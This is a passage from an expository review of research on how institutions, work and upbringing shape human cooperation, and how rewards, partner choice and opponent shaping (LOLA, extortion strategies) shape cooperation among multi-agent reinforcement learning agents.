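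Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to good norms*, found the opposite. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public goods game online in groups of three. In some groups, each player faced a 5 to 20 per cent chance of inspection each round, with a fine for keeping any money back. Players contributed an average of 46 per cent of their money without inspections and about 83 per cent with them, and more frequent inspections made little difference. In a later dictator game with a new partner, people from the inspected groups gave 32.4 per cent of their money, compared with 25.3 per cent for the others.

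The fines were too small to make contributing profitable. A player who kept one point gained 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the version of the game, while the expected fine was at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. Inspections may have worked partly by reassuring players that the others would contribute. If so, the players' later generosity could come from having belonged to a cooperative group rather than from learning that cooperation earns more points.

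The effect may also have been brief. It was 11.6 percentage points when the dictator game came right after the public goods game and 2.6 points when another game was played in between. The difference is not statistically significant, but an effect that fades within minutes would produce such a difference.

In the game that sometimes came in between, people could pay to punish someone who had taken money from a third person. Stagnaro and colleagues found that the inspections had no direct effect on this kind of punishment, whereas Peysakhovich and Rand had found that people punished selfishness more after playing under the cooperative rules. Punishment is one way for cooperators to resist exploitation, so enforcement from above may make people more giving without making them any better at dealing with cheats.

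*Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017) tested whether enforcement changes people's preferences or only their beliefs about others. Students in the Netherlands and Switzerland played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, in fixed groups of four, with 20 points to spend in each game. In most groups, one game had a rule that anyone who contributed less than a set minimum lost all income from that game for the round, while the other game never had a rule. The table shows how much more members of these groups contributed to the game without a rule than did members of groups with no rule in either game.

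| How the group got its rule | Average contribution in the regulated game | Extra contribution in the unregulated game |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed, minimum always 20 | 19.95 | 3.38 |
| Members vote, and the lowest vote becomes the minimum | 16.95 | 3.12 |
| Minimum is 20 if at least three members vote for it, otherwise 0 | 19.13 | 0.71 |
| Imposed, minimum rises over time | 17.38 | 1.98 |

In the first two versions, the effect on the unregulated game was 30 and 38 per cent as large as the effect on the regulated one. It came mainly from people giving more, since about as many people as before gave nothing. In the third version, groups adopted the full minimum in 93 per cent of rounds and nearly everyone complied, yet the effect on the unregulated game was indistinguishable from zero. Near-perfect cooperation under a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that people will cooperate more where the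 rule doesn't apply. Engl and colleagues looked for an explanation in the voting patterns but didn't find one.

After the 20 rounds, everyone played a single game without a rule, once with the same group and once with strangers. Players also stated how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, in whole points from 0 to 20. Expectations should not affect these answers, because the others' contributions are given. People who had played under either of the first two kinds of rule offered more, even to strangers, than people who had played without a rule. They also expected strangers to contribute more, so both their preferences and their beliefs differed.

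Much of this difference arose because the rules prevented a decline. Players without a rule offered far less than they had at the start of the session, while those with a rule had changed little. Watching others contribute less and less over 20 rounds seems to discourage people, and an effective rule spares them that experience. Only the groups that had voted on their minimum made significantly larger actual contributions to strangers than the groups without a rule.

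### Fishing alone or in a crew

People who depend on workmates for years get far more practice at cooperating than any experiment can provide. *Ode to the Sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) compares Brazilian fishing villages on a lake with others on the coast about 50 kilometres away. Lake fishers work alone, in small boats with light equipment. Sea fishers need larger boats and nets to handle the waves, currents and heavier fish, so they work in crews of two to eight, usually with the same people. Crew members must haul in the net together, and each can slack a little because the others can't easily tell how hard he is pulling. The two groups earn about the same.

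In 2008, 219 lake fishers and 102 sea fishers played games in which they typically earned more than two days' income. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the joint hunt game, a risky choice pays more than a safe one, but only if the partner also chooses the risky option.

| Decision | Lake | Sea |
|---|---|---|
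| Money sent in the trust game | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Money returned in the trust game | 32.6% | 43.5% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 27.9% | 39.8% |
| Donation to an orphanage elsewhere | 38.3% | 45.7% |
| Contribution to a public good | 35.4% | 41.8% |
| Fishers who chose the joint hunt | 31.9% | 50.0% |

Gneezy and colleagues combined the amounts returned, offered, donated and contributed into one index. Sea fishers scored 43.8 and lake fishers 35.6, and the gap was 5.9 points after adjusting for age, education, income and gender. The two groups took similar risks in a simple gamble, so willingness to take risks doesn't explain why sea fishers trusted more. The donations are the best evidence of transfer, because the orphans were neither crew mates nor neighbours and couldn't repay the gift.

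The researchers found little evidence that cooperative people had chosen to live by the sea. They met nobody who had moved between the sea and the lake, and the gap in cooperation hardly changed when they left out people who had moved to their village after they started fishing. Lake fishers who left their village or stopped fishing over the next four years had been about as cooperative as those who stayed. Movement in earlier generations is harder to rule out, though most families in the one sea village with records had lived there for at least two generations.

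People in the sea villages might also be more generous in general. To check this, Gneezy and colleagues returned in 2012 and gave the donation task to women who didn't fish. Those by the sea gave 24.1 per cent and those by the lake gave 27 per cent. This suggests that the difference between the fishers comes from their work, and that crew members don't pass their habits on to the rest of the village. But only 54 women took part, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups of women.

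The main comparison has weaknesses too. It includes only three sea villages, so one unusual village could strongly affect the result. About a quarter of the lake participants were women, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the sea participants, and gender was the only control that predicted the index. The estimated gap therefore depends partly on how well the analysis adjusted for gender.

In an earlier study of the same villages, Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) found that lake fishers were more willing than sea fishers to compete as individuals, though not in teams. This difference emerged with work experience. Gradual change on the job is therefore a more likely explanation than upbringing or ancestry, which should have produced a difference among beginners too. However, the same pattern could appear if people who disliked competing alone gave up lake fishing.

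Crew work combines shared fate with repeated meetings, so the fishing studies can't separate their effects. All the sea fishers had worked full-time in teams for at least two years, so the results don't show how quickly the difference develops or whether a sea fisher would keep his habits after moving to the lake.

### Rice farms and wheat farms

Rice farmers in China also depend on their neighbours. Paddy rice takes about twice as much labour as wheat, and farmers who share irrigation channels have to coordinate their use of water. In *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide*, Talhelm and English (2020) surveyed over 11,000 Chinese citizens and found stricter social norms in rice provinces than in wheat provinces. But Chinese regions differ in many ways besides their crops, so rice farming may not explain the difference.

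Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, found a better comparison in two state farms that the Chinese government set up 56 kilometres apart in the northern province of Ningxia in the 1950s. Only one could grow rice, because the other was on slightly higher and sandier land. The farms had similar weather and policies, and officials sent people to them with little regard for background or preference. Of the 234 farmers in the study, only one came from a province that mainly grows rice.

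In one task, the farmers imagined a business deal with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and decided how much to reward or punish that person. Rice farmers favoured friends over strangers by about 24 dollars more than wheat farmers did, roughly half the gap between students in Singapore and the United States. The correlation with the type of farm was 0.18, so farm type accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation between individuals. Rice farmers also drew themselves smaller relative to family members, a sign of a less individualistic outlook. The difference was not significant when the farmers drew friends instead of family.

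About a third of the rice farmers were growing other crops that year because water was short, and they answered much like the rest. The effect therefore doesn't depend on growing rice in the current season. It could come from years of experience or from living in a rice-growing community. The farmers' average age was about 47, so many had probably grown up on these farms, and the study can't separate the effects of their own work from those of childhood.

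There is also only one farm of each kind. A sample of hundreds of farmers can show that the two communities differ, but a popular manager or an old quarrel on one farm could have caused the difference. The evidence would be much stronger if the same contrast appeared across several pairs of farms.

### Mentors and carers in childhood

*The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), by Fabian Kosse and colleagues, reports a trial of Baloo and You, a German programme that pairs primary school children with volunteer mentors, mostly university students. Each pair meets about once a week for a year to play, cook or go on outings. The researchers drew lots to decide which children from disadvantaged families in Bonn and Cologne would get a mentor.

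The measure of prosociality combined the children's generosity in experiments, their trust in other people and their mothers' reports of everyday helpfulness. Children from better-off families scored higher on average, as did children who did more with their mothers or whose mothers had more prosocial attitudes. Mentoring raised scores relative to the control group, and the difference remained at a follow-up two years later.

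This is much stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the laboratory experiments provide. A lottery decided which children got mentors, so the effect can't be due to more caring parents seeking them out. The trial can't show which part of mentoring mattered, because a mentor provides attention, an example to follow and new experiences together. The mothers also knew whether their child had a mentor, which may have influenced their reports.

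A mentor is an extra adult who takes an interest in a child, so the trial has some bearing on whether children with several carers become more helpful. There is little direct evidence on this. Even if shared infant care made humans more helpful over evolutionary time, children with more carers today will not necessarily grow up kinder than others.

Tarsha and Narvaez (2023), in *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development*, list eight features of the environment in which human infants evolved, including care by several responsive adults, long breastfeeding, frequent touch and free play with children of different ages. They argue that these features help children develop empathy by shaping their oxytocin system, which is involved in social bonding. In support, they cite reports that nomadic foragers, who raise children this way, are unusually generous and egalitarian.

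These foragers provide all eight features together, and the adults also depend on one another for food, so an observer can't tell which of these conditions makes them generous. Comparisons within modern societies have a similar problem. A grandmother may help to raise a child because the family is close, or because a parent is ill or works long hours, and each of these could affect the child. The mentoring trial avoids this problem by assigning the extra adult at random, but the children were already at school, well past the early years that Tarsha and Narvaez consider most important.

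### Loyalty to one's own group

People who become more helpful to those around them may not become more helpful to everyone. In the business task on the Chinese farms, the largest difference was in how people treated the stranger, whom rice farmers punished more harshly for dishonesty. But sea fishers gave more than lake fishers to an orphanage outside their own society. Both rice farming and sea fishing make people depend on partners they know, so dependence alone doesn't determine how far their goodwill extends. The tasks also differ, though, because an orphan is a more appealing recipient than a dishonest trader.

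The laboratory experiments didn't test this limit. The strangers in them were anonymous students or internet users, and no participant had to decide how to treat a member of a rival group. Research on oxytocin gives some reason to expect a limit. Tarsha and Narvaez report that giving people oxytocin can increase empathy and helpfulness, but in some people, depending on their personal history, it increases envy and hostility towards outsiders.

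Most of the evidence on this limit comes from studies of war. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People exposed to more violence tended to be more active in their communities and more cooperative in experiments, often years after the fighting ended. A common threat may have made neighbours depend on one another, which would fit Tomasello's view that competition between groups strengthens cooperation within them.

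Exposure to violence is not random, though. Armed groups may attack the most active members of a community, and people with weak local ties may leave. Bauer and colleagues considered such explanations and still found the overall pattern convincing. They were less certain who benefits from the extra cooperation. There was some indication that it goes mainly to people's own group, in which case it would do little to prevent another war.

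Bauer, Cassar and colleagues tested this directly in 2014 with more than 1,000 children and adults in Georgia and Sierra Leone. Participants divided rewards with someone from their own group or from another. Those who had been more affected by war shared more equally with their own group but not with outsiders. The effect was clearest in people who had experienced the war between the ages of about 7 and 20. The children in the German mentoring trial were at the beginning of that age range, so conflict may lead children to help only their own group at the same age when a mentor can make them more helpful.

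## Simulated learners: the effect of rewards, resources and partner choice

With simulated agents, researchers can do something close to raising the same child twice under different conditions. A typical agent is a neural network that starts with random weights, acts in a small video game and learns only from the reward it gets there. If two groups of agents end up behaving differently, the cause must be the rules, the reward or chance, and repeated runs can rule out chance.

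### How two learners end up refusing

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world at once. At each step, every agent sees part of the map, picks an action and receives a reward. Many agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. Suppose an agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′. It then updates its estimate:

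Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores by choosing an action at random.

A one-off donation game has no next situation, so the estimate just moves part of the way towards the latest reward. For example, two learners, A and B, might start with all their estimates at 0 and move an estimate halfway to the latest reward each time.

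| Round | A's move | B's move | Rewards (A, B) | A's estimates (help, refuse) | B's estimates (help, refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | help | help | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | refuse | help | 3, −1 | 1, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | refuse | help | 3, −1 | 1, 2.25 | −0.5, 0 |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | 0, 0 | 1, 1.13 | −0.5, 0 |
| 5 | refuse | refuse | 0, 0 | 1, 0.56 | −0.5, 0 |
| 6 | help | refuse | −1, 3 | 0, 0.56 | −0.5, 1.5 |
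| 7 | refuse | refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0.28 | −0.5, 0.75 |

A refuses in round 2 as a random trial. B's estimates for helping and refusing are then equal, and it happens to help once more. A goes back to helping in round 6, when refusing no longer benefits it, but by then B refuses. After that, both prefer to refuse, and a random attempt to help usually earns −1, which lowers the learner's estimate of helping further.

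A gained 1 point in each of rounds 2 and 3 by refusing, but B then stopped helping, and A lost much more as a result. A's update rule doesn't link this loss to the refusal, because it credits the refusal with the 3 points and has no term for the effect on what B learns. This is naive multi-agent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment.

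Repeated play doesn't necessarily make agents cooperate. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained pairs of selfish agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 2 and raised its partner's by 4, and each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. In theory, cooperation can be stable in this game whenever that chance is above 50%. The agents could see each other's last move, yet they settled on constant defection. A learner does come to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player, so the difficulty arises when both agents start out knowing nothing.

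### Scarcity and the power to disable a rival

Cooperating is a single choice in a table of payoffs, but in other settings it usually takes a long series of actions that an agent has to learn. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two games that require such a series and varied the conditions in each.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a rival stayed away, then counted how often agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. Hitting a rival earned no points in itself, but agents learned to do it because an agent alone on the map gets all the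 apples. With two players, all competition is local, which also favoured the harmful strains in the experiments on bacteria.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. The researchers varied this distance and the bonus for a joint capture. A larger bonus or distance led to more wolves per capture. Some wolves learned to cooperate by finding each other before hunting, and others by finding the prey first and waiting for their partner.

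Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. The standard network had only two layers of 32 units. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. An agent that fails to cooperate may therefore lack the skill to do so rather than be selfish.

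More patient agents defected more in both games. Such agents favour whichever behaviour has the delayed reward. In Gathering that behaviour is aggression, because an agent must spend time hitting its rival before it has the apples to itself. The Gathering result therefore need not contradict the theoretical result that patience supports cooperation.

### Built-in guilt and envy

Later researchers tried changing what agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, using a formula that economists had developed to explain human behaviour. In a group of *N*, an agent with payoff *r*ᵢ experiences the reward

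*r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other members. Here α is not the learning rate but the weight on having less than others, a crude form of envy. The weight on having more, β, is a crude form of guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent with 10 apples among four with none would lose 0.5 to guilt, and an agent with none among four with 10 each would lose 50 to envy. Because agents eat at different moments, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually faded.

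Groups of five agents played two games that later studies reused. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, so each agent does better if others do the cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. Agents in both games can fine each other. The agent that imposes the fine loses 1 point, and its target loses 50. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

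When all five agents in Cleanup were guilty, two of them regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose sharply. Envy had no such effect, because fining other agents does not clean the water. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could preserve the apples by fining agents that overpicked, though the fines consumed much of what the group gained.

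Delaying the guilt or envy signal eliminated the benefit. Overpicking does its damage much later, so a learner struggles to connect the damage to the overpicking. Guilt and envy penalize the learner immediately.

Hughes and colleagues wrote the dislike of inequality into the reward, so their experiment can't show that an environment produces it. The agents learned the behaviour that followed from that dislike, such as the division of labour in Cleanup and the policing in Harvest. The researchers also concede that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, so nearly everyone in a group had to be guilty for cooperation to last.

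### Populations with different degrees of concern

Agents in a population can differ in how much weight they give to others' rewards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest called HarvestPatch. They expressed each agent's concern for others as an angle. An agent's target at 0° is to keep all the reward for itself, at 45° to receive as much as the average other player, and at 90° to leave everything to the others. Each agent received its own payoff minus a penalty for the gap between its target angle and the angle of the actual division.

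In some populations every agent had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The table shows total reward and equality, which is 1 if every agent gets the same reward and 0 if one agent gets it all.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
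| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot in total but shared it very unequally. Someone had to eat the apples, even though every agent was built to prefer that others have them, so a few agents specialised in collecting rewards while most worked for the group. The median agent earned more in mixed populations than in purely altruistic ones, with 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup.

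The best mixed populations averaged 75°, and no uniform population had that angle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, which McKee and colleagues credit for the advantage. At 45°, where the two kinds can be compared directly, mixing made little difference. The advantage may therefore come largely from agents that give a lot of weight to others' rewards but still some to their own. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles slightly improved median reward in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but had no detectable effect of this kind in Cleanup.

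Agents developed some habits that the reward did not specify. The researchers studied one successful population per game. Agents with higher angles kept further apart while harvesting, so no patch became crowded. In Cleanup, they tended to go and clean while there were still apples to pick.

### Choosing partners

Partner choice can produce cooperation without any change to the reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained populations of selfish Q-learners on a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators received a reward of 3 each, and two defectors received 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector received 4 and the cooperator received 0. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's last action and picked a partner, who could not refuse.

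Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When agents could choose their partners, cooperation developed in four phases over about 15,000 training episodes.

1. Agents choose their partners badly and learn to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, they learn to pick partners who have just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. The cooperators get picked so often that cooperating starts to pay.
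3. From about episode 5,000, agents learn to defect against partners who have just defected, and exploitation declines.
4. By about episode 15,000, most meetings end in mutual cooperation and most agents play tit-for-tat.

Partner choice therefore first helped exploiters find victims, and supported cooperation only once enough agents had learned to retaliate. Tit-for-tat did not earn the highest rewards in the third phase. An agent that punished a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round, so fewer agents chose it as a partner, while unconditional cooperators benefited from the punishment without this disadvantage. A longer record of past behaviour might reduce this problem, because others could then see whom the agent had punished.

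The result also depends on how often agents act at random. With more random moves, the population passed through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. With too few, it never reached cooperation, even after twice as many episodes. The agents optimize only their own reward, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would keep cooperating if pairing became random again.

### Random and uncertain stakes

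Baker tried to produce reciprocity by making agents unsure how much they had to gain from each other's success. At the start of each training episode, the program randomly divided the agents into groups and drew new weights that set how much each agent's reward depended on its own payoff and on its group mates' payoffs. An agent could be in a group of one, which made it purely selfish. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise varied between agents.

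With his payoffs, an agent gains from helping in any single round if its own payoff makes up less than two thirds of its reward. This is only sometimes true of the partner, and an agent that can't tell when has to judge from the partner's actions. It therefore has a reason to reciprocate both cooperation and defection.

Baker then tested the agents in the original selfish game, with no sharing and no noise. They cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity never appeared when partners in training always shared rewards equally and knew it. It also failed to appear when both agents saw the same noisy information, and they went back to constant defection. Including older versions of the agents in training made the result much more stable, which suggests that the variety of opponents matters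 too.

In some three-player games, agents also learned to treat a partner they had never played according to how it had behaved towards someone else. This was less reliable than direct reciprocity and needed a lot of practice against older versions of themselves. In Cleanup and Harvest, random sharing produced cooperation whether or not the agents were uncertain about it. Uncertainty therefore seems to matter more for learning whom to trust than for learning to look after a common resource.

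In Oasis, another of Baker's games, three agents need food to survive and there is enough for two. Selfish agents all died about equally often. When agents had random and uncertain stakes in one another's rewards, pairs formed alliances, and the same agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The group did better overall, but the two allies cooperated at the third agent's expense.

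Baker added random reward sharing to the training, and reciprocity and alliances emerged from it. The agents still reciprocated in a game without sharing, but this only partly tests whether reciprocity outlasts the incentive, because their training had included selfish episodes and they were not trained further on selfish rewards alone.

### Why shared reward produces cooperation and idling

The most direct way to make agents cooperate is to give each of them the group's average reward. In the donation game, helping then raises each player's reward by 1 whatever the partner does, so learners A and B, with the same update rule, would now learn to help.

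In larger groups, shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own actions achieve. If five agents split their harvest equally and one picks an extra apple, its reward rises by only 0.2. If the harvests of the other four each vary independently by about one apple, the shared reward varies by about 0.4, twice the effect of the extra apple. With 17 agents, this variation is four times the effect of the extra apple. An agent may also stand still while the others pick five apples, receive a reward of 1 and learn to keep standing still. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

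*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) compared individual and shared reward in a wide range of games, using three learning algorithms. In one game, agents carry molecules around to keep two cycles of chemical reactions going, and everyone benefits if both cycles run. Selfishness isn't much of an obstacle here, so shared reward can't help much. Shared reward lowered the average reward in training from 82 to 49 with A3C, from 186 to 74 with V-MPO and from 238 to 5 with OPRE. Each figure comes from a single training run, but reward fell with all three algorithms. The researchers suspect that some agents became lazy and left the work to others.

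The opposite happened in their version of Cleanup, where only agents with shared reward did significantly better than random play. Shared reward seems most useful when no agent would otherwise do a necessary job, and most harmful when agents would have learned what to do from their own rewards.

Shared reward also gives an agent an incentive to keep helping selfish partners. If its reward is the pair's average, it gets 1 for helping a partner who always refuses and nothing for refusing. In the ordinary donation game, the agent would lose 1 every round by helping that partner. The agent is also unlikely to meet such a partner in training, since its partners have the same reward and learn to help as well. Baker argues that if agents see only cooperation while they learn, there is no guarantee of how they will respond to defection.

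### Melting Pot: tests with unfamiliar co-players

Melting Pot is a set of games designed to test how agents treat strangers. Agents train together in a game for a billion steps, then stop learning and play the same game with co-players they have never met. In some tests the strangers are a small minority, and in others a single trained agent joins a group of them. The original version had 21 games and about 85 of these tests.

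Agents with shared reward did worse overall in these tests than agents with individual reward. One of the clearest cases is a game based on two people who want to attend a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both gain if they agree, but the one who gets their preferred concert gains more. The table shows the average reward in training and in one of the tests with strangers.

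| Algorithm | Individual reward: training, then strangers | Shared reward: training, then strangers |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 10.8, 8.3 | 10.2, 1.9 |
| OPRE | 10.4, 8.9 | 10.6, 1.6 |
| V-MPO | 7.8, 1.9 | 8.1, 0.6 |

Both kinds of reward led to similarly good training scores, but the results differed when agents played with strangers. A3C and OPRE agents trained on their own payoffs kept most of their reward, while those trained on shared payoffs lost most of it. Leibo and colleagues explain that the agents trained on shared payoffs had learned only how to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them. They report a similar pattern in the stag hunt, which has the same structure as the Brazilian fishers' joint hunt game. However, training on individual payoffs does not guarantee that agents will do well with strangers. V-MPO agents did badly with them under both rewards, and in the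 concert game's other test with strangers, every kind of agent scored between 0.9 and 2.3.

Melting Pot's main score counts only what the tested agents earn for themselves, so a cooperative agent can score low. In one prisoner's dilemma test, for example, a single agent joins seven unconditional cooperators and scores highest by exploiting them. The researchers also measured the earnings of unfamiliar partners, who earned more on average alongside agents trained on shared reward, except in games that those agents had never learned to play well. By that measure, the agents' generosity transferred to new partners, but it did not withstand exploiters.

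Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests, and ran each training procedure three times per game instead of once. Agents still knew the map and the rules when they met unfamiliar agents. A stricter test would change the game as well. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) does this by training agents on five Melting Pot games and testing them on a sixth.

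### Competition and shared reward in an open world

In most of these games, the dilemma is the main problem an agent faces. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) uses a larger world, similar to Minecraft, in which four agents gather materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters. There are 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, and many depend on earlier ones. Normally, each agent earns 1 point for an achievement and a little for staying healthy.

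The researchers compared this individual reward with two alternatives. In the competitive version, agents could attack each other, earning 1 point for an attack and losing 0.5 for being attacked. In the cooperative version, all four agents received the group's collective reward. Agents completed fewer achievements under either alternative than under individual reward. Ye and colleagues think that shared reward made it harder for agents to tell which of their actions had earned it, though they did not test this explanation. Agents also stayed closer together under shared reward and further apart under competition.

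Achievements measure skill, so the experiment doesn't show which agents were more willing to help. The competitive version also added both attacks and a reward for them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being able to harm a rival from the effect of being rewarded for it. In Gathering, agents became aggressive when apples were scarce, even though attacking earned no direct reward.

Agents rewarded individually cooperated in one unplanned way, by sharing the crafting tables they need to make tools. They used their own table less than 10 per cent of the time, whereas four agents picking tables at random would do so about 25 per cent of the time. Building a second table earns nothing, so an agent does better to use an existing one. The agent that built it did so for its own purposes, and helped the others by leaving it behind.

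## Simulated learners: the effect of who they train against

When learner A refused to help in the donation game, it taught learner B to stop helping too, and A's update rule didn't account for the loss of B's help. In opponent shaping, an agent instead chooses its actions partly for what its partner will learn from them. This can lead two selfish agents to cooperate or let one exploit the other, and the outcome depends heavily on the partners each agent meets in training.

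### Learning to influence another learner

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a shaping method known as LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its weights, θ₁, to raise its expected reward, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its partner's weights, θ₂, would stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that a naive partner's next update will make. That update depends on how the LOLA agent plays. If the agent returns cooperation and punishes defection, for example, its partner learns to cooperate more, which raises the agent's own later reward.

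Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent lost 1 point a round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. When two naive learners played each other, each lost an average of 1.98 points a round. Two LOLA agents lost 1.06 each, mostly because they learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent lost 1.28 and the naive learner lost 1.54. Both did better than agents in the all-naive pairs, but the LOLA agent benefited more.

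In its basic form, the method lets an agent read its partner's weights, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. It also assumes that the partner is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this inconsistent, because when two LOLA agents train together, each expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. It was therefore somewhat puzzling that LOLA agents cooperated at all, and a later explanation starts with extortion.

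### How extortion works

An extorter makes cooperation its partner's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gains. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can do this with a fixed rule based only on the previous round. The table gives one of the paper's examples.

| Last round | Extorter's payoff | Partner's payoff | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
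|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the partner always cooperates, and let *x* be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates in the long run. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which it cooperated and 7/26 after a round in which it defected, so

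*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 7/11. The partner earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter earns 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the remaining 4/11, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3.

A partner that retaliates with a single defection loses more than it gains. If the extorter cooperates in that round, the partner gets 5 points instead of 3. However, the extorter's chance of cooperating next falls from 11/13 to 1/2, and this also lowers its chance of cooperating in later rounds, because it is likelier to cooperate after a round in which it cooperated. In total, the partner can expect 9/11 fewer cooperative moves from the extorter, a loss of about 2.45 points for a gain of 2. If the extorter defects in that round, the partner gains 1 point by defecting too but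 later loses about 1.91.

More generally, Press and Dyson proved that this rule keeps the two average scores on a straight line, whatever the partner does:

extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

A partner that cooperates at random in half the rounds earns about 1.52, and the extorter earns 2.56. If the partner never cooperates, both earn 1. The partner can improve its own score only by improving the extorter's three times as much, even if it has a longer memory.

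Refusing to cooperate makes sense only if the extorter might change its rule. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, where a player can reject an unfair offer and leave both players worse off. A partner that only adjusts its play to raise its own score cannot refuse in this way, and it ends up cooperating fully. People seem to behave similarly when they believe that protest is useless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computers. In long games where people knew their opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and over half of the extorting programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

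Extorters do badly against each other. If both players use the rule in the table, each player's score minus 1 has to be three times the other player's score minus 1. This is possible only if both scores are 1, so they end up defecting forever. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) shows that extortion is therefore never part of an equilibrium within a single population. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) adds that selection replaces extorters with more generous strategies except in very small populations. But two extorters that are still learning can escape mutual defection, since each would earn more by giving in to the other.

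### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, built an account of cooperation on this fact. It has three steps.

1. An agent that can observe its partner learning discovers how to extort it.
2. Two extorters that train against each other become more cooperative, because each makes cooperation profitable for the other.
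3. A population that contains both naive learners and shaping agents keeps both pressures going. Playing naive learners draws agents away from constant defection and towards extortion, and playing other extorters moves them on to cooperation.

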